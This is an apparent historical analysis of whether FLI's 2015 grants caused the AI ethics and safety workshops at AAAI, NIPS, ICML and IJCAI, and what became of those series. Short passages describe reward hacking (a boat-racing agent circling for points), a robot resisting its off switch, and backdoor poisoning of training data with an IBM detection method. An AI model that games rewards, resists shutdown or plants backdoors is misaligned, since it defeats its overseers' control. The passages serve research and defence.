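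The workshops' broad framing brought together people who tested aircraft systems, people who debugged Google's software, and people who worried that machines might resist being switched off. It also made it hard to measure how much AI safety research the workshops included. A paper on finding bugs in TensorFlow programs and a paper on machines that manipulate their owners could both appear under "reliability", but only the second was on a subject that machine learning conferences had previously neglected.

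## Did the grants decide when the workshops began?

The claim that the 2015 grants drove the workshops can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence. It may mean that without the grants the workshops would never have existed, that they would have started later, or only that they would have been smaller or had other speakers.

A grant can be necessary for one workshop without being necessary for its subject to reach the conference. If FLI had rejected Wooldridge's application, the Oxford team might never have proposed its ethics workshop at IJCAI, but Walsh could have proposed one instead.

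Nobody can prove any of these claims without knowing what would have happened in 2015 without Musk's money. But dates can rule some of them out, because a cause has to come before its effect. The relevant date is the deadline for workshop proposals, which fell months before the event.

### When the organisers had to commit

Musk made his pledge on 15 January 2015, and FLI announced the awards on 1 July, with payments due to start in September. FLI's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015), dated 16 August, still described the $7 million as money "we plan to award". The table lists the main events alongside these dates, with a NIPS workshop on fairness for comparison.

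| Event | Proposals due | Call for papers | Held | Stage of FLI's program when proposals were due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Ethics, AAAI | 1 June 2014 | By 18 July 2014 | 25 January 2015 | Before the pledge |
| Fairness workshop, NIPS | 2 August 2014 | Unknown | 12 December 2014 | Before the pledge |
| AI, Ethics and Society, AAAI | 15 June 2015 | By 31 July 2015 | 13 February 2016 | After the pledge, 16 days before the awards |
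| Algorithms Among Us, NIPS | 1 July 2015 | Unknown | 10 December 2015 | The day of the awards |
| Ethics for Artificial Intelligence, IJCAI | 3 November 2015 | Unknown | 9 July 2016 | After payments were due to start |
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML | 12 February 2016 | 5 April 2016 | 23 June 2016 | After payments were due to start |
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, NIPS | 18 July 2016 | 13 September 2016 | 9 December 2016 | After payments were due to start |
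| Interpretable Machine Learning, NIPS | 18 July 2016 | Unknown | 9 December 2016 | After payments were due to start |
| AI, Ethics and Society, AAAI | Unknown | Unknown | 4 February 2017 | Probably after payments were due to start |

These are the conferences' published deadlines. Organisers may have sent their proposals earlier, and chairs sometimes accept late ones, so a gap of a few days proves little. AAAI's deadline for 2017 is unknown, but the previous two were in June, so it probably fell in mid-2016.

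The Austin workshop was even more independent of the money than its October 2014 papers suggest. In *Workshops at the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, Wong (2014), one of AAAI's workshop chairs, asked for proposals by 1 June 2014, more than seven months before the pledge. The chairs "particularly" encouraged interdisciplinary workshops with organisers or participants from outside AI, so a day on ethics was the sort of workshop they wanted.

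The Phoenix proposal was due 16 days before the awards, so no award can have caused it. The pledge could have played a part, since people in the field knew by June 2015 that FLI was about to fund a few dozen projects. But Walsh had already run one successful workshop and needed no new reason to run another. The grantees' afternoon could easily have been added later, because the workshop's call for papers was not due to AAAI until 31 July and submissions stayed open until 23 October. It is unknown whether Walsh's June proposal already mentioned a session for grantees.

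The timing is hardest to judge for "Algorithms Among Us". NIPS accepted applications for symposia from 11 May to 1 July 2015, the day FLI named its grantees. Weller's full proposal to FLI was due on 17 May, so he may have been working on both applications in the same weeks. FLI's panel met in late June, and he could have heard the result a few days early. But Osborne and Shanahan had no grants to wait for, and three people rarely plan a symposium for over a thousand people in a few days. The hope of a grant may have encouraged Weller, but the grant itself came too late to give him the idea.

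FLI knew the organisers in other ways. Conn lists Shanahan as a speaker at a dinner FLI held in San Francisco on 29 June, two days before the deadline. That September, Osborne and Shanahan spoke about AI safety at a London event that FLI and CSER arranged for an audience including members of parliament. These contacts explain FLI's involvement in the symposium better than Weller's $50,000 does.

Only the events from IJCAI 2016 onwards had deadlines late enough for an award to have caused them. The timing is suggestive at IJCAI and ICML, where grantees proposed a workshop at the first opportunity. Proposals for IJCAI's July 2015 workshops had closed on 15 November 2014 (IJCAI 2014), so the 2016 meeting was the first IJCAI that a grantee could have planned for. ICML also met in July 2015, so its 2016 meeting was the first open to grantees too. The first NIPS deadline after the awards was 18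 July 2015, 17 days later, and no grantee is known to have proposed a safety workshop for it.

The dates also rule out the Phoenix meeting as the origin of the ICML workshop in June 2016. Taylor and Liang were both on the Phoenix schedule for 13 February and both helped to organise the workshop, but ICML's deadline for proposals was 12 February, so the organisers had presumably sent theirs before any of them spoke in Phoenix.

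### What the conferences had before 2015

AAAI held a symposium on machine ethics in November 2005. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who spoke in Austin ten years later, helped organise it. The association's presidential panel on long-term AI futures met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where FLI held its own conference in 2017. Most of the panelists doubted that an intelligence explosion was coming but thought the subject deserved study.

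Russell and colleagues list several other efforts that did not depend on FLI. A British research council had sponsored a set of principles of robotics, and Stanford had announced a hundred-year study of AI. AAAI had set up a committee on the impact and ethics of AI and held a symposium called "The Nature of Humans and Machines" in November 2014.

Robotics researchers were particularly active. The University of Liverpool page about the Austin workshop also lists press coverage of a British project on verifiable autonomy, which started in December 2014. The *Financial Times* magazine and the *Mail Online* ran stories about it. So a month before the pledge, a group at a British university was already working on making robots behave ethically and getting publicity for it. Soon afterwards, the group sent a speaker to the Austin workshop.

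Smaller conferences were also getting ethics workshops. On 12 January 2015, three days before the pledge, Bonnet (2015), in *RDA2-ETHICS*, extended the paper deadline for a workshop on the rights, duties and ethics of autonomous agents, to be held in Salamanca that June. Another workshop, on the policy and ethics of human-robot interaction, was scheduled for 2 March in Portland, Oregon. Its organisers wrote that many leaders in the field thought "the time is now" to begin drafting guidelines (ISPR, *Call*, 2015). No award could have helped bring about either workshop, and the organisers must have begun planning before anyone had heard of the pledge.

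These examples are nearly all about ethics, and mostly about robots. They do not show that machine learning researchers were about to hold workshops on misspecified objectives or on systems that encounter unfamiliar data. Researchers had much less to build on in those subjects, so the grants could have made more of a difference there.

The best comparison within machine learning is the fairness workshop at NIPS in December 2014. Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised it to discuss how to keep automated decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, from treating groups of people unfairly. The deadline for proposals was 2 August, five months before the pledge. The workshop returned at ICML in July 2015 and ran as a standalone event in New York in November 2016. None of the three workshops had any known money from FLI. So a new subject about the social effects of machine learning could establish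 itself at these conferences in the same two years without a program of 37 grants.

The comparison is imperfect because companies and lawyers had immediate reasons to care about fairness. Discrimination was already illegal in many of the settings that fairness researchers studied, and the White House had warned in a May 2014 review that big data could make it worse. No similar group had an immediate reason to care about machines that resist being switched off. The fairness workshop shows that growth without FLI was possible, but it is only moderate evidence that AI safety would have grown as quickly.

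### What else was changing

Deep learning, which trains large layered networks on huge amounts of data, is the most obvious rival explanation. It had transformed image and speech recognition since 2012, and people worry more about technologies that work. Several of those involved gave this as their reason. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper from researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, begins with rapid progress in AI and the attention it had drawn to AI's effects on society. The organisers of the IJCAI workshop wrote, on the University of Oxford page, that recent progress had caused "some researchers and pundits" to raise concerns. They wanted to bring practising AI researchers into a debate that had mostly gone on without them.

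NIPS was also expanding. It went from 38 workshops in 2015 to 50 in 2016, so proposers of every kind had a better chance. AAAI did not expand its workshop program. It had 15 workshops in Austin according to the abstract of *Reports on the 2015 AAAI Workshop Program*, or 16 according to another version of the same report, and Albrecht and colleagues list 15 in Phoenix, so Walsh had to compete with other subjects for a place each year. The extra room at NIPS may have helped the two workshops in Barcelona, but it can't explain the ones at AAAI.

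Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* probably contributed to the workshops, but it came out in Britain in July 2014, too late to influence the proposal for the Austin workshop, which was due a month earlier. It could have influenced the papers people sent to Austin that October, and it certainly influenced the atmosphere in which the NIPS researchers talked over dinner that December. It also influenced Musk, who recommended it on Twitter in August, so some of its effect on the workshops may have come through FLI's grants.

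The Puerto Rico conference and its open letter are harder to separate from the money, because Musk's pledge followed within days. One organiser, Walsh (2015), described the letter at length in *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats*, published on 16 January 2015, and disclosed that he had been an early signer. He thought AI that threatened society was probably decades away, and joked that researchers had been predicting it in 30 or 40 years for the last 30 or 40 years. He was more concerned about autonomous weapons and the future of work. He had arranged a debate on weapons at the Austin conference between Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, who wanted a ban, and the roboticist Ron Arkin, who opposed one.

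The article does not mention Musk's $10 million pledge. Walsh may have finished writing it before the pledge became public the previous day, but either way he already had reasons for holding the workshop that were different from FLI's. He opened the article with warnings from Stephen Hawking and Musk, so their fears did influence him, even if only because he wanted to answer them.

The letter also had effects that no grant paid for. According to Open Philanthropy, a program director at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of it, and Russell then argued for putting language similar to FLI's into one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Conn wrote that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the Puerto Rico meeting, and that "essentially everyone" there had signed the letter by the end. This surely exaggerates how new the subject was,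 but if it is even roughly right, the meeting changed researchers' minds six months before FLI awarded any grants.

New funders appeared too. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) records discussions in March and April 2015, while FLI's applicants were still waiting for decisions, and lists Amodei and Steinhardt as scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy. So the main organiser of the ICML workshop was connected to a second, much richer funder before he had an FLI award. The research company OpenAI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence were both announced in December 2015, two months before the ICML deadline. Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Centre and CSER later sponsored the reliability workshop in Barcelona.

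Company and government interest in 2016 came too late to explain much. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that March, a month after the ICML deadline. The White House began its series of AI workshops in May. In August, three weeks after the deadline for the NIPS interpretability workshop, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA invited bids for a program on explainable AI. Five large technology companies announced the Partnership on AI, a body to study good practice, in September, after proposals had closed for every 2016 workshop in the table. These events may have increased attendance and encouraged people to submit papers. They can't have caused the workshop proposals, except that the AlphaGo match and the White House workshops perhaps prompted some of those for Barcelona.

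### One cause with two effects

Google's purchase of DeepMind, reportedly for £400 million, helped start the public argument about superintelligence that drew in both Musk and the researchers at the 2014 NIPS banquet. Musk's reaction led to the grants, and the researchers' reaction helped make room for a symposium. Someone who saw only a large gift in January and a symposium in December might well conclude that the gift had produced the symposium.

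A common cause could make grants and workshops increase together even if neither affected the other. Grants coming first wouldn't show that they led to the workshops, either, because a billionaire can promise money within a day, while a conference workshop takes most of a year to organize. The money would therefore tend to come first even if it had no influence.

The same problem arises with individuals. FLI scored applicants partly on their qualifications and their likely effect on the research community, and those are the qualities that help someone to get a workshop accepted. Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose that 50 of FLI's 300 applicants were well-connected people with a 20% chance of organising a workshop in the next two years, and that the other 250 had a 2% chance. Suppose also that the grants had no effect on these chances, and that FLI funded 25 of the well-connected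 applicants and 12 of the rest. Then:

funded: (25 × 0.20 + 12 × 0.02) / 37 ≈ 14% organise a workshop

not funded: (25 × 0.20 + 238 × 0.02) / 263 ≈ 4% organise a workshop

Grantees would be nearly four times as likely as rejected applicants to organise a workshop even if the money had done nothing. So a count of grantees among workshop organisers, however high, can't show whether the grants decided when the workshops began.

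A fairer test would compare applicants who only just won with those who only just lost, since the two groups should be similar apart from the money. FLI's program nearly allowed this comparison. Open Philanthropy reported that about eight of the 37 projects were below the cutoff when it decided to contribute, so most of them probably would not have been funded without its $1,186,000. But it did not name the eight, and FLI has not published the names of the applicants it rejected. Even with both lists, eight projects would be too few to support much of a conclusion about something as uncommon as organising a workshop.

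If rising interest led to both the grants and the workshops, some workshops should have appeared before the grants, and others where no grant money went. Both kinds exist. If the grants also had an effect of their own, some workshops should have had organisers who came together through the grants, or have taken place soon after the awards at conferences that had not held such workshops before. The 2016 workshops at IJCAI and ICML fit that description.

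### How good is the case for the grants?

The ICML workshop is the best place to look for an effect of the grants. All six organisers had some connection with the grants, and they came from four institutions on two continents. Conn mentions two dinners on machine learning safety that Krakovna arranged in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2015 so that researchers and grantees could meet and discuss promising directions. Four of the six organisers worked nearby, at Stanford or at MIRI in Berkeley. Nobody has published the guest lists, so the link is speculative, but one would expect a grants program to lead to a workshop in this way, by introducing people who have just committed to similar projects, some of whom propose a workshop a few months later.

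The competition could also have influenced people who didn't receive grants. About 300 applicants had to think of a project on safe or beneficial AI in the first weeks of 2015, and FLI rejected more than 260 of them. Open Philanthropy believed that the process had prompted researchers in neighbouring fields to consider how they could work on safety and had made such work seem more legitimate, though it was unsure how large these benefits were. If Open Philanthropy was right, the competition may have led to some of the papers and audiences at workshops whose organisers never had FLI money. Comparing winners with losers would not show this effect, because both had applied.

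However, most of the people who mattered had started before the grants. MIRI had been working on the risks of advanced AI for well over a decade. Open Philanthropy thought that eight of the grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. It thought these recipients would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects anyway. It did not name them, but MIRI, which supplied two of the ICML organisers, fits the description.

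Money for the events themselves was also easy to replace. Open Philanthropy later gave Stanford $6,771 to support a NIPS workshop on machine learning and computer security. One interested funder can cover a sum that small, and by 2016 there were at least four. When the reliability workshop moved to Barcelona without FLI's sponsorship, three other sponsors replaced FLI within six months.

The sceptic is very probably right that the workshops would have happened without FLI's grants, but has a much weaker case that they would have happened as early. Funders that were ready to pay in late 2016 might not have been ready a year earlier, and some had become interested partly by watching FLI's program. Open Philanthropy had used its contribution to take part in the selection and learn about the field. Amodei, who sat on FLI's review panel, later wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five others,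 including the grantees Steinhardt and Christiano. So an estimate of what would have happened without FLI can't assume that every other influence would have stayed the same.

### Event by event

The table gives a judgment on each claim. "Probably" and "possibly" are estimates based on the dates and the people involved, since no organiser has said on record what would have happened without the grants.

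| Event | Would not have existed without the grants | Would have come later | Would have been smaller or had other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI, January 2015 | No | No | No |
| NIPS symposium, December 2015 | No | Unlikely | Possibly |
| AAAI, February 2016 | No | No | Yes |
| IJCAI, July 2016 | Possibly | Probably | Yes |
| ICML reliability, June 2016 | Unlikely | Probably | Probably |
| NIPS reliability, December 2016 | Unlikely | Possibly | Probably |
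| NIPS interpretability, December 2016 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly |
| AAAI, February 2017 | No | No | Possibly |

The only doubt about the Austin workshop is whether Tegmark would have spoken there if FLI had had no grants program to advertise, and that isn't enough to change the answer.

The symposium in Montréal would have needed another sponsor or a smaller budget, and someone else to build its website. Mallah would not have been on its panel on research priorities. Dietterich, Bostrom and Liang were well enough known for the organisers to invite them without grants, although Liang's project gave him a particular reason to talk about safety.

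IJCAI is the only conference that might not have had a workshop without FLI's grants. Three of the workshop's four organisers belonged to a project that FLI funded, and its contact was Boddington, a philosopher working on the project in Oxford's computer science department. It is not obvious that this group would have proposed a workshop without the grant. But IJCAI would probably have had an ethics workshop before long, because it invited organisers to continue workshops from AAAI, Walsh had a successful one to continue, and Rossi, the conference's previous president, was working on the subject. The next IJCAI was in Melbourne in August 2017, so without the Oxford team, the first workshop would likely have come about a year later and had a different program.

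At ICML the delay would probably have been shorter. Steinhardt, Liang and Dietterich were already interested in reliability and had the standing to get a workshop accepted. If they had missed the February deadline, their next chance would have been NIPS, which took workshop proposals until 18 July 2016. By then Amodei and colleagues had published their list of five practical problems in preventing accidents, three other sponsors were willing to pay, and a proposal for a first workshop in December would have been easy to write. On that reasoning, the grants brought the workshop forward by about six months. The delay without them could have been longer if the six organisers met through FLI, or there might have been none if Steinhardt had always meant to propose a workshop for that summer.

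The Barcelona reliability workshop depended on the grants mainly through its predecessor in New York. The Barcelona organisers could tell the NIPS chairs that a similar workshop had just taken place, and three of them had already worked together on it. Without that experience, they might have waited until 2017. The interpretability workshop, which no grantee organised, did not depend on the grants in this way. FLI's sponsorship probably affected, at most, who could afford to attend.

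The Phoenix workshop is the clearest case in which the grants changed the program but did not create the event. Walsh and his colleagues described the workshop as a response to an "increasing appetite", inside and outside the field, for discussing the ethics of AI. They used nearly the same words for the AAAI workshop in San Francisco a year later. Walsh had been filling the room since before FLI had any money to give, which supports a claim that organisers would naturally make anyway.

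## Did the workshops continue after the grants ended?

The 2015 grants lasted three years at most, so nearly all of them had run out by the end of 2018. If the workshops had depended on the money, they should have become rarer or smaller around then, but overall they did not. The series closest to the grants does seem to have stopped at the end of 2017, though, and the ones that lasted had looser ties to FLI.

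### From reliability to alignment

Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild returned to ICML in Sydney on 11 August 2017. The organisers were Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Weller and Smitha Milli of Berkeley (ICML, 2017). Steinhardt and Weller had received 2015 grants, though Weller's had probably run out. Hadfield-Menell and Milli had worked with Russell.

The call for papers from Steinhardt and the other organisers lists no sponsor. They set two deadlines a month apart, so that people who had to arrange travel could get an early answer. The topics now included "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score in a way its designer never intended. As an example, the organisers linked to an OpenAI article about a program that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by going round in circles and hitting targets, without ever finishing the race.

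Four months later, at NIPS in Long Beach, the same circle of people put alignment in the title. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues, in *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, began with the observation that people who act on someone else's behalf often have incentives of their own, and they expected the same trouble with machines. They wanted papers on three problems:

- how a machine can learn complicated goals from people's preferences
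- how to keep it reliable when conditions change or someone tampers with its data
- how to allow for limited reasoning and missing information, both in the machine and in the person using it

The last of these covers a weak point in the off-switch argument, which works best when the owner makes no mistakes. The talks included *Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment* (2017) by Evans, a 2015 grantee.

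In Barcelona a year earlier, the organisers had listed value learning in their own call, but the official NIPS abstract left it out. By December 2017 they evidently saw no need for caution. Of the five organisers, only Steinhardt had held a 2015 grant. Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan had worked with Russell, and David Duvenaud and David Krueger have no known connection with the grants. The workshop's page lists no sponsor.

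FLI also held its own event in Long Beach, a one-day workshop on the ethics of value alignment, right after NIPS. It organised the workshop with the Berggruen Institute and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR (Kumar, 2018, *FLI December, 2017 Newsletter*). The participants discussed which values a machine should have if the technical problem of alignment can be solved, and who should choose them.

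Neither the reliability workshop nor Aligned Artificial Intelligence seems to have returned under the same name after 2017. Lack of money is a poor explanation, although the timing fits, because three other funders had already replaced FLI in Barcelona and a workshop costs very little. The group had run four workshops in eighteen months and may have tired of organizing them.

### A conference on ethics

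At AAAI, a full conference seems to have replaced Walsh's workshop. In February 2018, AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) launched the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), held alongside AAAI's own meeting in New Orleans. The call for papers, AIES's *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, asked for work on value alignment, human-level AI and "controlling AI", as well as on fairness, law and jobs. According to *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018), a retrospective, the meeting sold out with more than 300 people registered; AAAI had limited its workshops to 65 people each.

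FLI's grantees helped run the first AIES conference. Its program guide, *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018), lists Rossi as one of four program chairs and Rossi and Conitzer as two of the five steering committee members. Marchant, who had helped Wallach design the first Hastings workshop, was another program chair. Russell, Selman, Wallach, Boddington and Walsh were on the program committee.

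The conference reached people outside FLI's circle, and grantees were less prominent among the speakers than at Walsh's last workshop. Five of the 32 talks had a 2015 grantee as an author (Rossi, Conitzer, Wallach, Weller and Wooldridge), compared with four of 11 at the workshop, although the workshop count also included grantees' team members.

In one of the other 27 talks, Ryan Carey returned to the off-button problem. He showed that the robot in the off-switch game can lose its reason to leave the button alone if its programmers wrongly describe what the owner might want. A robot that is wrongly confident about its owner's goals learns nothing from the owner's attempt to stop it, so it may carry on.

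FLI was one of six sponsors. The others were the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (a charity), DeepMind's ethics group, IBM, the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers and Tulane University. IBM had its own reason to take part, since Rossi worked there by then. Tulane and DeepMind each provided a reception. Twenty of the 65 students who applied received free registration and a travel grant, though the guide does not link these to any one sponsor.

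AIES's *Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, & Society* (2025) gives the numbers of papers for every year since:

| Year | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 162 | 61 |
| 2019 | 220 | 70 |
| 2020 | 211 | 71 |
| 2021 | 278 | 106 |
| 2022 | 235 | 79 |
| 2023 | 237 | 68 |
| 2024 | 468 | 150 |
| 2025 | 748 | 238 |

Submissions to the conference rose by about a third in 2019, the first year after the grants ended, which suggests that it did not rely on them. They then fluctuated, and in 2023 were only slightly above the 2019 figure. They doubled in 2024 and rose by another 60% in 2025, after ChatGPT had drawn wide public attention to AI, and this later growth had little to do with FLI's 2015 grants.

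The sponsors have also changed. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation, AAAI and ACM's special interest group on AI paid for the student program. AIES's *Ninth AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), the website for the October 2026 meeting in Malmö, lists Google and IBM as sponsors, but not FLI. The money still pays for much the same things as FLI's bursaries did at IJCAI in 2016. According to AIES's *Sponsorship Opportunities*, sponsors can help keep fees low and pay for student scholarships.

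### Safety engineers arrive

Two newer series, SafeAI at AAAI and AISafety at IJCAI, have "safety" in their names. SafeAI first met in Honolulu on 27 January 2019. *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019) lists its editors' employers as a French state research institute, the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and universities in Cambridge, Liverpool and Valencia. None of the five editors had held a 2015 grant. The nearest link to the grants is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, the Cambridge partner in the centre that FLI funded through Bostrom.

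The sessions covered automated driving, attacks on machine learning and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of task. CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) counts 22 papers and reports that a team from IBM won the best paper prize for a method of detecting "backdoors". An attacker creates a backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data, such as images of stop signs that have a small sticker on them and are labelled as speed limits. The finished system then misreads any stop sign with that sticker. IBM's method examines the activity inside the network for all the examples with the same label. Genuine speed limit signs and doctored stop signs produce different activity, so they form two clusters, and an engineer can remove the suspicious one.

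AISafety met in Macao in August 2019, with sponsorship from CSER. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019) lists eight editors, including Richard Mallah of FLI, who had organised the grantees' afternoon in Phoenix. Mallah also joined the organisers of SafeAI and appears in the opening slides for its New York meeting, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020). In the slides, the organisers warned that, with so many disciplines in the room, it was "probably possible to harshly criticise any paper here today", and asked people to be constructive.

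According to *The IJCAI-ECAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues, 2022), Mallah was still an organiser when AISafety met in Vienna in 2022. FLI's visible contribution to both series was therefore one person's work over several years, much as it had been in Phoenix. No document shows that FLI paid for either series.

By its fifth edition, in Washington in February 2023, SafeAI ran for two days. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues report in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (2023) that they accepted 17 of 48 submissions as full papers and 11 as posters. Each session had a discussant to criticise the papers. Russell spoke on a panel about AGI and alignment, Conitzer gave an invited talk on cooperation between AI systems, and Russell and Rossi reviewed papers. The organisers thank AAAI but no outside funder.

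AISafety was much smaller in 2024, when it met in South Korea. *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the workshop received 11 papers and accepted 8. The two series belong to different conferences, so this doesn't prove a decline, but 11 is low for a year when submissions to AIES doubled. By then, researchers had many other places to send safety papers.

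The table shows who ran each event and who is known to have paid for it. For AIES, it covers the program chairs and steering committee in 2018, and the conference and program chairs in 2025.

| Event | 2015 grantees among the organisers | Sponsors or funders named |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML 2017 | Steinhardt, Weller | None |
| Aligned Artificial Intelligence, NIPS 2017 | Steinhardt | None |
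| AIES 2018 | Rossi, Conitzer | FLI and five others |
| SafeAI 2019 | None | None |
| AISafety 2019 | None | CSER |
| SafeAI 2023 | None | None |
| AISafety 2024 | None | None |
| AIES 2025 | None | National Science Foundation, AAAI and ACM's AI group, for students |

Grantees organised the events in 2017 and 2018. After that, other people organised them, and grantees took part as speakers and reviewers. This fits with the subject spreading, but senior researchers may also have handed over the work because they were busy.

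### FLI's second round and its fellowships

FLI continued its grantmaking after the first round with a second competition, announced in the December 2017 newsletter. There, Kumar called the first round successful and listed "interdisciplinary workshops on AI" among its results. For the second, FLI asked for "technical research or other projects" that would make AI beneficial and robust, meaning that its benefits come with some guarantee.

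In July 2018 FLI awarded about $2 million to ten projects, under a third of what it had given in 2015. The first round had included driverless cars, trading programs and the labour market, but the second concentrated on AGI and the problems that would arise with much more general systems. All ten awards were for research, whereas in 2015 Wallach and Vardi had received grants for meetings. Stefano Ermon and Evans received grants in both rounds.

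One of the new grantees was José Hernández-Orallo of Valencia, who received money to study different kinds of AGI and the risks of each. Hernández-Orallo was also an organiser of AISafety and, from the start, of SafeAI. The first SafeAI took place only six months after the second-round awards, and the organisers must have proposed it well before then. The grant may have paid for some of Hernández-Orallo's research time, but it is unlikely to have started the SafeAI series.

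In *Our work*, FLI describes the first program as running "from 2015-2017" and counts it among its proudest achievements. Since 2021 it has mostly supported researchers through fellowships for doctoral students and postdocs in what it calls AI existential safety, and in 2024 it added one on AI governance in the United States and China. The fellowships are named after Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. FLI's other recent calls have been for work on a global AI agreement, how AI shifts power, religious views of the future and online videos about AI, not for conference workshops.

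Future of Life Institute (FLI) money can still reach a workshop indirectly. Researchers can apply to join FLI's *AI Existential Safety Community*, whose members can request travel support and are invited to FLI's own workshops. Professors who join can get funding for students and postdocs. A student or postdoc who presents a poster at NeurIPS may therefore be there at FLI's expense. Similarly, Liang spoke at ICML in 2016 about work that an FLI grant had supported.

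The membership list also roughly shows where the early organisers went. Seven people organised the two workshops of 2017, and five of them are among the 64 faculty members listed: Weller, Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Krueger. Steinhardt and Hadfield-Menell, who were students in 2016, are now professors at Berkeley and MIT and can train their own students. A grant that helped someone stay in the subject for ten years would have done more for later workshops than any payment for a room or a flight. But people apply to join the list, and FLI has money to offer them, so the list would attract safety researchers whether or not the 2015 grants had influenced them.

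### What the conferences accept now

Researchers had few workshops for proposals on AI safety in 2015, but they no longer depend on one or two regular series. *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference*, by Alon, Annunziata and colleagues, lists 49 workshops in Philadelphia, more than three times as many as at the 2016 conference in Phoenix. One was about data and tests for AI safety. According to MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, its president, Peter Mattson, called for standard safety tests at the workshop. The participants also discussed governance.

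Safety workshops have also continued at the machine learning conferences. ICML had a workshop called Next Generation of AI Safety in 2024 and one on technical AI governance in 2025, and NeurIPS had one on safe generative AI in 2024. The titles vary from year to year as the organisers and the fashionable problems change. NeurIPS now rejects more than three-quarters of workshop proposals, so the disappearance of a title, including Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, is very weak evidence of declining interest in the subject.

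### What survival proves

There are three ways in which the workshops could have been related to the grants. They may have needed the money throughout, needed it only to get started, or never needed it. Suppose somebody considers these equally likely in 2017. Suppose also that workshops on the subject had a 20% chance of continuing after the grants if they needed the money throughout, and an 80% chance otherwise. The workshops did continue, so:

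needed throughout: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

needed only to start: 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 44%

never needed: 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 44%

The figures are invented, but any others would lead to the same conclusion as long as the last two chances are equal. The workshops' survival is strong evidence against the idea that they depended on FLI's money. It doesn't help settle whether FLI started something lasting or paid for something that would have happened anyway, which is what people argue about.

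Even the first conclusion needs some care, because funding did not stop when the 2015 grants ended. FLI sponsored AIES in 2018, made new grants that summer and lent Mallah's time for years afterwards. CSER and Open Philanthropy had begun paying for workshops before the 2015 grants ended. The workshops outlasted one program, in a field where total funding was probably rising.

Separating the other two explanations requires looking at where each series came from. AIES has the longest record, but it grew out of a workshop that Walsh had proposed before FLI had any money to give, so its survival is weak evidence that the grants mattered. SafeAI and AISafety started late and mostly through people FLI had not funded in 2015, which suggests demand outside FLI's circle. By 2019, though, the earlier workshops may have contributed to that demand.

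The workshops from the 2016 reliability workshop through Aligned Artificial Intelligence look most like something the grants helped to start. The same people kept returning, and new ones joined. The Future of Life Institute also brought several of its grantees together at Asilomar in January 2017, where Russell, Rossi, Evans, Weller and Conitzer gave talks on value learning and then discussed where the subject should go next. Within thirteen months, Weller had helped to organise the ICML workshop, Evans had spoken at the NIPS one, and Rossi and Conitzer were on the steering committee of AIES. All of them were already working on related subjects before Asilomar, so the meeting may only have helped them coordinate.

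Andreas Theodorou is a clearer example of how one workshop can lead to later ones. In 2016 Theodorou co-wrote a talk on transparent robots for the IJCAI ethics workshop, which FLI's bursaries had helped people to attend, and by 2023 was helping to organise SafeAI. Theodorou had no known FLI grant and may have paid for the trip to New York without a bursary. A list of grantees would not show this kind of effect, and finding out whether it was common would require tracing the careers of many such speakers.

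## Did the money change what researchers worked on?

FLI and Open Philanthropy wanted established researchers to take up problems they would otherwise have left alone. A workshop can return every year without bringing anyone new to its subject, and if its speakers present work they would have done anyway, the funder has achieved little.

### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy, one of the program's two funders, reviewed it in April 2017, less than two years after FLI announced the awards and while many projects still had a year to run. Open Philanthropy had hired Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition in 2015 while working at Bostrom's institute. FLI read the review before Open Philanthropy published it, as it had with the 2015 account of the grant.

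In that earlier account, which GiveWell published, Open Philanthropy said it would follow the projects by discussing with FLI the annual progress reports that grantees owed FLI, and by keeping track of papers and conference presentations. This was a sensible way to learn what grantees produced, but not what they would have produced without the money. In 2015, Open Philanthropy did not expect ever to say with confidence how far the projects were succeeding, because most of the benefit would come from the field's long-term development. In 2017, it expressed low confidence in its verdicts.

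It sorted projects as follows:

| Open Philanthropy's description | Projects |
|---|---|
| Especially good for the growth of the field | 4 |
| Promising, and unlikely to have happened otherwise | 9 |
| Policy work | 6 |
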